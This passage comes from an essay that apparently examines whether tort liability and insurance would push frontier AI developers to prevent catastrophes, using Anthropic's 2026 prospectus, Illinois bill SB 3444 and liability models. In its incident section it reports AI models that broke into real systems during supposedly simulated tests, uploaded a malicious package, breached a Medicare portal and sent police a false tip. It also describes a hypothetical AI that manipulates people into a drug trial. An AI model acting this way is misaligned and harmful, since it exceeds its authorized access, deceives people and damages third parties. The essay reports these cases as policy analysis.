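- Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Hackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.
- A questionnaire can record that a company uses encryption but often misses whether it has set it up properly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, and customers who improved their security saved little.
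- Insurers lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Some of the lawyers they hired after an attack made this worse by keeping the details out of written records, in case a court later demanded them.

The last of these is especially damaging because a lawyer who hides the cause of an attack lowers the insurer's bill for that attack but makes the next one harder to prevent.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring some safeguards, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can profit even from careless customers if it charges them enough.

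A better argument is that even a crude premium discourages companies from doing too much of a risky activity. If the company in the example earned $40 million a year before damages and had to pay $100 million for insurance, it would close, as it should. But a premium that depends only on size gives a company that stays open no reason to buy the precaution.

### Trout's conditions

Trout gives the most developed account of when insurance reduces harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market that would benefit if governments relied more on insurers. However, Trout finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

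In this account, insurance can improve safety only if something already leads companies to take too little care, such as limited assets or neglect of small probabilities. How much it then achieves depends on the customers, the risk, the insurer and the market. Trout argues that insurers do most under these conditions:

1. The customers are a few large companies. Inspecting one big customer costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
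2. Liability is clear and preferably strict. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety.
3. Claims arrive soon after the harm. With a disease like asbestosis, an insurer learns decades too late that it charged too little, and the person who set the price may have left.
4. The insurer is a specialist or a mutual, meaning an insurer owned by its customers. The members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to press one another to be careful.
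5. The insurer has few competitors, so it keeps more of the benefit when it makes customers safer. Under negligence, however, a monopoly insurer might oppose higher safety standards, because courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does.

The fuel tank insurers met only some of these conditions. Their customers were numerous and mostly small, and several insurers competed for them. Premiums worked anyway, probably because anyone could check a tank's age and material, which predicted leaks well. Insurers' ability to tell how safe a customer is may therefore matter more than the structure of the market.

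### When the loss is too large to insure

Trout argues that insurers can do the most to improve safety when the risk is catastrophic. An insurer that has promised to pay billions can't wait for accidents to learn what to charge, so it has to study the risk and inspect its customers in advance, as nuclear insurers do. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the risk of catastrophe to make insurers wary of selling large policies at all. Both can be right, because insurers have good reason to monitor their customers closely once they could lose a great deal, but they try to avoid taking on that much risk. Trout accepts that insurers usually respond to a new catastrophic risk by leaving the market. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost them $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

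Rarity is one reason. An insurer covering all 26,000 or so sites in Michigan after 1995 would have paid for about 670 leaks a year, and chance alone would rarely have changed that number by more than 8 percent. An insurer covering 100 companies like the one in the example would pay nothing in about nine years out of ten, and at least $100 billion in the other. Fair premiums would total $10 billion a year, but the insurer would need $100 billion available from the first day. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, premiums would have to rise by half. A rival that charged far too little could also win customers for years before a disaster exposed the mistake.

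If the risk is new as well as rare, the insurer also has to guess the probability. Trout finds that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well once they have identified them, but badly when nobody has imagined them. Trout's best example is nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years. Trout says this was roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. But such estimates are hard to check because there have been so few serious accidents, and Heyes, who also studied nuclear premiums, doubted that insurers knew the odds.

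Insurers normally reduce their risk by covering many customers, but this fails if one event can hit all of them. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service, which could harm companies in every country and industry at once. Each new customer then adds to the largest possible loss without spreading the risk.

The insurer also has limited capital. An insurer that had $20 billion and promised to pay $100 billion would itself be judgment-proof, with little reason to charge for losses above $20 billion. Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their promises, which is one reason insurers sell so little cover for offshore wells and nuclear plants. Because the cover is small, the premium reflects only a small part of the harm, as with the $500 million policy in the first table.

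Even a small policy could make a company safer if the company can't legally operate without one. An insurer with $500 million at stake would gain $250,000 a year from the $30 million precaution. Because the company would pay for the precaution, the insurer could make it a condition of cover. This works only if no other insurer would drop the condition to win the business, which supports Trout's preference for a single specialist insurer or a mutual.

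Governments can provide the capital that insurers lack, but they are often bad at pricing risk. Michigan's tank fund, for example, charged flat rates. After insurers withdrew from terrorism cover, the US government agreed to share their losses from future attacks. It also charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that, as a result, insurers are less careful than those in similar programs in other rich countries.

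## How exposed are frontier AI developers, and what have they done about it so far?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering. The company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Few companies have described a remote but catastrophic liability so openly before an accident. Frontier AI developers have a great deal to lose and little insurance, and one briefly backed a bill that would have shielded them from most claims after a disaster. But liability alone explains little of what they have done so far. Their more costly safety steps, such as delaying a model, seem to have more to do with regulators, customers and the founders' own beliefs.

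### Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its S-1 filing to risks. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also described its safeguards as incomplete and acknowledged that its best models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

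Anthropic's managers have clearly thought about disaster, whereas BP's engineers at Macondo apparently never analyzed the risk of a blowout when they changed their plans. However, a company selling shares also has a legal reason to publish warnings about disaster, because investors can sue if it hides a known risk. Such warnings don't show how much the company has spent on preventing the dangers they list.

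The prospectus also covers more ordinary liabilities. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses, with no upper limit. A business sued over something Claude produced may therefore be able to recover its losses from Anthropic. BP made a similar promise to the owner of the Deepwater Horizon rig. Sellers also reports a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

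Anthropic went ahead with its share sale on November 18, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, and Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

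Investors could have taken the warnings seriously and still paid the high price. An investor who saw a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that made the shares worthless would expect to lose only 0.1 percent of the shares' value a year, and hopes of profit could easily outweigh that.

### What each company could lose

The owners of a frontier AI developer could lose far more than victims could collect, because most of the company's value lies in profits it has not yet earned. The next table compares the five main American developers.

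| Company | Size | Other large businesses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worth $1.5 trillion at its November 2026 offering price | None | Its co-founders, and a trust that chooses most of the board |
| OpenAI | Not listed, but may list at more than $1 trillion | None | A nonprofit foundation |
| SpaceX | Worth $1.765 trillion at its June 2026 offering | Rockets and satellite internet | Elon Musk |
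| Alphabet (Google) | Profit of about $130 billion in 2025 | Advertising and cloud computing | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Profit of about $60 billion in 2025 | Social media advertising | Mark Zuckerberg |

The SpaceX figure is from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that three American companies would go public in 2026 at more than $1 trillion each. But OpenAI will probably not go public until 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

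At the offering price, Anthropic's shares were worth $1.5 trillion, 15 times the cost of the $100 billion disaster in the running example, so limited assets would not weaken shareholders' reason to prevent a disaster of that size. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing the whole company would cost them $1.5 billion a year on average.

Much less money would be available to pay victims. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments before the offering at $122 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at $131 billion. The shares Anthropic itself sold in the offering added about $79 billion before fees, bringing the total to a little over $200 billion. Its adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, so it could not pay a very large award out of current earnings.

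Victims might also have to share Anthropic's cash with its suppliers. The company has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70 percent of them, or $441 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its total commitments as high as $750 billion. Suppose a disaster did $500 billion of harm and bankrupted Anthropic while it still had $200 billion. If its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion and ranked equally with victims, victims would receive about 21 cents on the dollar. If the suppliers could resell all the computing power, they would have nothing to claim, and victims would receive 40 cents.

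These contracts also make Anthropic vulnerable to a loss of customers. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave at short notice. If a serious incident drove them away, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers and could go bankrupt long before any court awarded damages. Similarly, a nuclear operator can lose more from the destruction of its reactor than from claims by the public. Anthropic therefore has strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster, even one for which it would never owe compensation.

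OpenAI is in a similar position because it also depends almost entirely on AI. Alphabet and Meta are different because their advertising businesses could survive an AI disaster, and victims could claim the profits. Liability should therefore add more to their existing incentives than to Anthropic's. However, a parent company's wealth matters only if a court can reach it. Under the *Bestfoods* ruling, a parent that kept its AI work in a subsidiary would usually be protected.

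### Insurance and the lack of it

Developers hold very little insurance by comparison. In October 2025 the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had bought cover for new AI risks with the help of Aon, an insurance broker. The cover was worth up to $300 million, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), but the Financial Times also cited a person familiar with the policy who said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the insurance an American nuclear plant has to carry.

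Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that make AI models. He said insurers could not afford a mistake by one developer that caused losses in many places at once. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at the same time.

Insurers have also been removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any claim arising from the use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. But a customer whose insurer won't cover AI claims has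 more reason to demand an indemnity from the developer, which would shift the risk to a company that can't insure it either.

The insurance gap has already cost Anthropic money. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Insurance did not cover the full amount, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of it from its own funds. The shortfall is not surprising, because insurers often exclude intellectual property disputes, according to Abrams (2025), who heads claims at an insurer. The settlement is a poor guide to catastrophic liability, because Anthropic had chosen to download the books and the payment was only a thousandth of the company's later market value.

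Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic has advertised for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* to build its insurance function "from the ground up" and bring together work that several departments had been doing separately. The person hired would decide when to insure a risk, bear it, pass it to others by contract or reduce it by changing how the company operates. The company might also set up a captive, an insurer that it owns.

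A company that pays its own claims avoids moral hazard, but no outsider inspects its safeguards or charges it more when they are weak. Unless it sets money aside for claims, it may also have spent that money on computing before a disaster happens. We can't infer from developers' low level of cover how seriously they take the risk, because insurers won't sell them much more and, in Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average profit would not buy enough to cover a catastrophe anyway.

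### The fight over Illinois bill SB 3444

Developers have responded more directly to liability by lobbying. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for "critical harms". These are harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage (PPC Land). A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for a critical harm only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly (Legilist's *SB 3444* (2026)). The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026).

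The protection would have removed liability for negligence only when the harm was catastrophic. A developer that carelessly caused $1 billion of property damage would have owed nothing, while one that caused $900 million could still have owed all of it.

OpenAI supported the bill in April, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Critics reacted angrily, and a lawyer at the research group LawAI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. A month later, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the liability shield. The shield was the bill's central provision, so OpenAI presumably knew it was endorsing it, though it may have originally wanted the bill for its reporting rules. The most obvious explanation for its support is the threat of liability.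 OpenAI's legal exposure had not changed a month later, so the best explanation for the reversal is concern for its reputation.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The bill was narrower than the poll question, since it would have left companies liable for smaller harms and for recklessness, but the result suggests why OpenAI found the liability shield hard to defend.

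Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026). The bill's new liability was for harm to children, and it relied on disclosure to address catastrophes.

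Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) then showed no progress since the Senate sent it to a committee on February 18. It is unclear whether either bill went further.

### From liability to regulation

Developers had already divided over liability in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop most of the enforcement that could occur before any harm and to hold companies responsible afterwards. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

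Anthropic's 2024 proposal relied mainly on what happened after an accident, but the company has since moved toward regulation that applies before one. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) argued that measures such as transparency laws were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training.

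A company that wanted only to reduce its expected damages would not ask the government for power to stop its own work. Anthropic may have asked because it believes in the rules, but they would also bind its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by emphasizing how dangerous they are. A company can believe in a rule and also benefit from it, so the steps it takes at its own expense are better evidence of its motives than its requests to lawmakers.

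### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several developers found that their models had entered outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured cybersecurity test had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

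Other companies had similar problems. In June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In a different kind of incident, Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide in July, ABC News reported.

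It is unclear whether anyone has claimed damages over these incidents. The harm seems to have been small, so any awards would probably be trivial for companies of this size. The incidents matter more as warnings, because a misconfigured test that lets a model into one company's network could in other circumstances let it into a hospital or a power grid. Transocean had a similar warning from its North Sea well four months before the Macondo blowout, but did not pass the lesson on to the Macondo crew.

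Liability does not easily explain why developers publish such incidents. Johns-Manville and DuPont kept evidence of harm private for decades, which made it harder for victims to sue. Anthropic has published detailed criticism of its own models that a plaintiff's lawyer could later use against it in court. If it expected large claims and cared only about their cost, it would have had reason to publish less.

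Regulation explains part of this openness. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, although a break-in that did little damage might not qualify. Silence was also risky, because the companies whose systems the models entered might have revealed the break-ins themselves, and customers would probably forgive a disclosure more readily than a cover-up. But a company could have met its legal duties with much shorter reports, so conviction probably contributed too. The openness also had limits, as the three-month delay in telling the Australian government shows.

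### Spending on safety and holding models back

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. That total doesn't show how much went to safety, and safety spending would be hard to separate from the rest because a test that finds a model behaving badly may make the model both safer and easier to sell. The same problem arose with reactors, where good maintenance prevented both accidents and lost sales.

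Delays are easier to observe, and they cost money. Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if testing revealed problems, and that this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that by late November the company had delayed training its next model. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The delay goes a little further than that, but how much it shows depends on how long it lasts and how far Anthropic falls behind its competitors.

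Fear of damages could justify a delay like this. Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, so a month of extra testing that cost it $1 billion in profit would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a company-destroying disaster by more than 1 in 1,500. But shareholders would lose the same amount whether the collapse came from damages, a loss of customers or a government shutdown, so we can't tell from the delay which of these the company had in mind.

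Regulation clearly caused one interruption in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No lawsuit has been shown to affect a frontier model as quickly.

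But competition discourages developers from slowing down to reduce risk. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Such a company may see the losses from delay as certain and immediate, and the losses from a disaster as remote. TEPCO faced a similar choice when admitting the danger of a tsunami might have forced it to close its plants.

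### Who makes these decisions

Professional managers ran most of the companies in the earlier examples and could expect to leave within a decade. Founders have far more power at the leading AI developers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

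Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust with employees' support. Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at SpaceX, and Page and Brin at Alphabet also have enough votes to keep control through a disappointing quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no such block of votes, and the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board.

Founders who can't easily lose their jobs have less reason to compromise safety to meet an earnings forecast. They may also expect to still be in charge when claims arrive. But the special share at Anthropic carries no right to profits, so the founders could in principle sell much of their ordinary stock and keep control. They would then decide how much risk the company took while other shareholders bore more of the loss.

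The trustees have nothing to lose financially from a lawsuit, so liability gives them no personal reason to prefer a safer course. The trust is meant to make them consider the public's interest directly. Mowshowitz doubts that it will do much for safety in particular and describes it as a body for good corporate governance.

Secure voting control also makes a founder's beliefs matter more than they would at an ordinary company. The founder can delay a model because they believe AI is dangerous, even if shareholders object, or release it sooner because they believe a rival would be less careful.

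## Would liability make frontier AI developers price a catastrophe?

Founders who expect to run their companies for decades have a reason to care about claims that arrive late, whereas most of DuPont's 1984 directors had left by the time the public heard about PFOA. The leading AI developers are also worth more than almost any company in the earlier cases, so their owners have more to lose.

Liability would therefore probably make the richest developers price a disaster that investigators could trace to one model and that cost no more than the company was worth. It would do much less to make developers price a disaster that had no clear culprit or that cost many trillions of dollars. It could also discourage them from looking for dangers.

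### How AI compares with the other industries

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has enough to lose | Texas wells improved once drillers had to post bonds | Yes for the largest firms, up to about $1 trillion |
| Victims can trace the harm | Investigators traced fires to particular power lines, but DuPont had a good chance of escaping | For some disasters |
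| Someone knows a precaution that works | PG&E changed its circuit-breaker settings, and gas stations replaced old tanks | For some dangers |
| Claims soon follow the decision | BP paid within months, asbestos makers after decades | Often, though lawsuits are slow |
| Decision-makers will still be there | Many executives had left before claims arrived | Mostly |

Tracing the harm may be the hardest condition to meet. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, logs can show what it did. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Tracing is even harder if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*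 (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

Even victims who identify the model usually have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, victims need evidence that the test would have changed what it released. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when strict proof would leave a whole class of deserving victims without compensation, as they did for people with cancer from asbestos. That is a good reason to expect compensation but a weaker one to expect deterrence, because the courts relaxed the rules long after the companies had sold the asbestos, and a developer deciding today can't be sure they will do it again.

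Some precautions against AI disasters are cheap and obvious. Cutting the test computers off from the internet would have stopped the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 during supposedly simulated tests. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for a model that hides what it is trying to do, but a company can always delay release. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer probably couldn't defend a reckless release by arguing that the model's behavior was impossible to prevent.

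A developer also could not use its rivals' equal carelessness as a defence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs had none.

AI may cause harm within hours, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that years or even decades can pass between a lawsuit and a final judgment. A founder who expects AI to transform the economy within five years may give little weight to damages due in ten.

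Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that a firm will act, as BP showed at Macondo. A firm's response also depends on whose losses it counts. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else.

### A $1 trillion disaster

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm to the public, and extra testing would halve that chance. Anthropic's figures from November 2026 give two measures of what the developer could lose: a little over $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, or the whole company, which the offering valued at $1.5 trillion.

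| Whose saving | Loss counted per disaster | Yearly saving if liability is certain | Yearly saving with an even chance of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer, counting only its cash | $200 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Developer, counting its market value | $1 trillion | $500 million | $250 million |

If the testing cost $300 million a year, it would be worthwhile for society. A developer that considered only the cash it could lose would not pay for it. A developer that also considered its market value would pay if it was certain to be held liable, but not if it had an even chance of escaping liability.

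The answers differ because cash roughly measures what victims could collect quickly, while market value measures what the owners could lose. A company worth $1.5 trillion that owed $1 trillion could sell new shares to pay the debt, or victims could take most of the company in bankruptcy. Either way, the existing owners would lose $1 trillion. Deterrence depends on the owners' loss, so market value is usually the better measure.

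But this works only if the company keeps its value after the disaster. Suppose customers left, the government restricted its models, and the shares lost $1.3 trillion in value before any court ruled. Liability could then cost the owners only the remaining $200 billion. Preventing the disaster would still be worth $750 million a year to them in this example, but liability would account for only $100 million of that. The rest would come from the loss of the business, as it does for the owner of a nuclear reactor.

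So liability adds most to a developer's incentive to prevent a disaster when the business would otherwise survive, for example if a model badly harmed outsiders but customers had no reason to stop using it. The added incentive shrinks relative to the harm as disasters get larger. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. In a disaster that size, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company could lose only about 9 cents for each dollar of harm.

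### Why liability might work

Trout asked in 2025 whether developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Trout thought the bill might bankrupt many of the start-ups and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, but by November 2026 its cash alone was ten times the $20 billion bill, so the case that the largest developers can pay is now much stronger.

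Liability also gives frontier developers a stronger incentive because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Victims would have fewer possible defendants to consider, and the responsible company would be less able to leave others to pay. Asbestos claims, by contrast, spread to more than 8,000 defendants and insurers, many of which had little to do with the original decisions.

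Liability can also give cautious people inside a company more influence. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, the chief lawyer can tell the other executives that thorough testing may protect the company in court. Lawsuits can bring out facts companies would rather keep private. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. The case is not about a catastrophe, but a developer that expects a court to examine its testing schedule has a reason to follow it.

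### Why it might not

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) gives three reasons why developers spend too little on safety: they can't pay for the worst disasters, they are racing one another, and regulators can't keep up with them.

The first point is somewhat weaker now that AI companies' share prices have risen. Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, as an example of a loss too large for any AI company to cover. Anthropic could now pay that from its cash if its suppliers didn't claim the money first. Friedman is still right that no AI company could cover the losses from a pandemic, and a fall in AI share prices could leave the companies less able to pay for smaller disasters too.

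The race to release first is a more serious objection. Suppose the first company to release a much better model gains $300 billion in value, and a month of extra testing lowers a developer's chance of being first by 5 percentage points. The delay costs $15 billion on average. For owners with $1.5 trillion at stake, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing the company by more than 1 in 100. If the delay cost only $1 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 1,500. A race can therefore make precautions far more expensive, but it doesn't remove the threat of liability.

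Trout came to think that racing between companies mattered more than their inability to pay, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That is only an intuition, but Trout also cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey doesn't show that competition holds the research back.

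Supporters of liability can reply that it would slow every developer, so each would lose less by waiting. This holds only if courts can enforce judgments against a developer's rivals. A foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurs could ignore a judgment, as Weil acknowledges.

Friedman's third point is a problem for regulation but not for liability, since courts can judge new technology without waiting for detailed rules. It is also less true than it was, because in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models much faster than any lawsuit could have. However, that speed doesn't show that the government knows which precautions to require.

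Ramakrishnan raises the different objection that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company can cite its research to show that it took reasonable care, but victims can use the same research to prove what caused their injuries and to show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. This is especially troubling for AI because the companies facing the lawsuits hold much of the expertise and evidence.

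Industrial history strongly supports this objection. DuPont's executives decided to study the effects of PFOA only after someone sued, and asbestos makers controlled what their researchers could publish. AI developers have so far been more open about their models' break-ins, but that may change once an incident costs billions.

Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer facing a ruinous claim might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. It would have little left to lose if a second disaster followed. Ohlrogge found that companies polluted more as they approached bankruptcy, which is consistent with this, although those companies may instead have run out of money for repairs.

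Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could penalize secrecy by adding damages if a developer failed to look for or disclose the harm it caused, or had not hired independent investigators. Ignorance would then cost the developer more, but only if someone eventually discovered the harm.

### Making developers pay without proof of fault

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It proposes strict liability for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI briefly supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that took the opposite approach and would have removed liability for negligence at similar thresholds.

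If several developers contributed to a model, the bill would let victims collect full damages from any one of them, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's losses. US senators from both parties have also pushed to make AI companies liable, including under criminal law, for attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

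Victims would still have to show which model caused the harm. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) argues that the case for this kind of rule depends on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Frontier developers are best able to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but they can't buy insurance for much of it.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it should work better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one of the article's examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a disaster that would do $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below add the cost of each safety program to the expected loss.

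| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. If courts treated the advanced program as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster. Its total cost would be $50 million, so it would choose the advanced program. But if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to comply, so it would stay with the basic program and risk losing in court. A negligence rule therefore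 helps less than Ramakrishnan suggests.

Under strict liability, a developer with more than about $40 billion at stake would choose the comprehensive program. Under negligence, it would choose that program only if courts required it, because otherwise it could adopt the advanced program and owe nothing. Strict liability may therefore be the better rule for the most valuable AI companies, provided that victims can trace the harm to the developer.

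Strict liability could also push risky work toward companies that can't pay, as seems to have happened in the American spill data. A tiny company could hardly afford to train a frontier model, but a large one could put its AI work in a subsidiary. The institute's summary of its bill includes no requirement to hold insurance or a bond, the kind of requirement that changed the behavior of small Texas drillers.

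### Damages for near misses

No court can collect damages after human extinction, and few could after a disaster that destroyed the legal system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI, therefore wants developers to pay earlier. His *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability combined with punitive damages for "near misses", smaller harms that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their injuries might be worth a few million dollars, but the system's deceit would suggest that the developer had also risked something far worse. The court would add the expected cost of that larger risk to the damages. If it thought the developer had taken a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, it would add $100 million.

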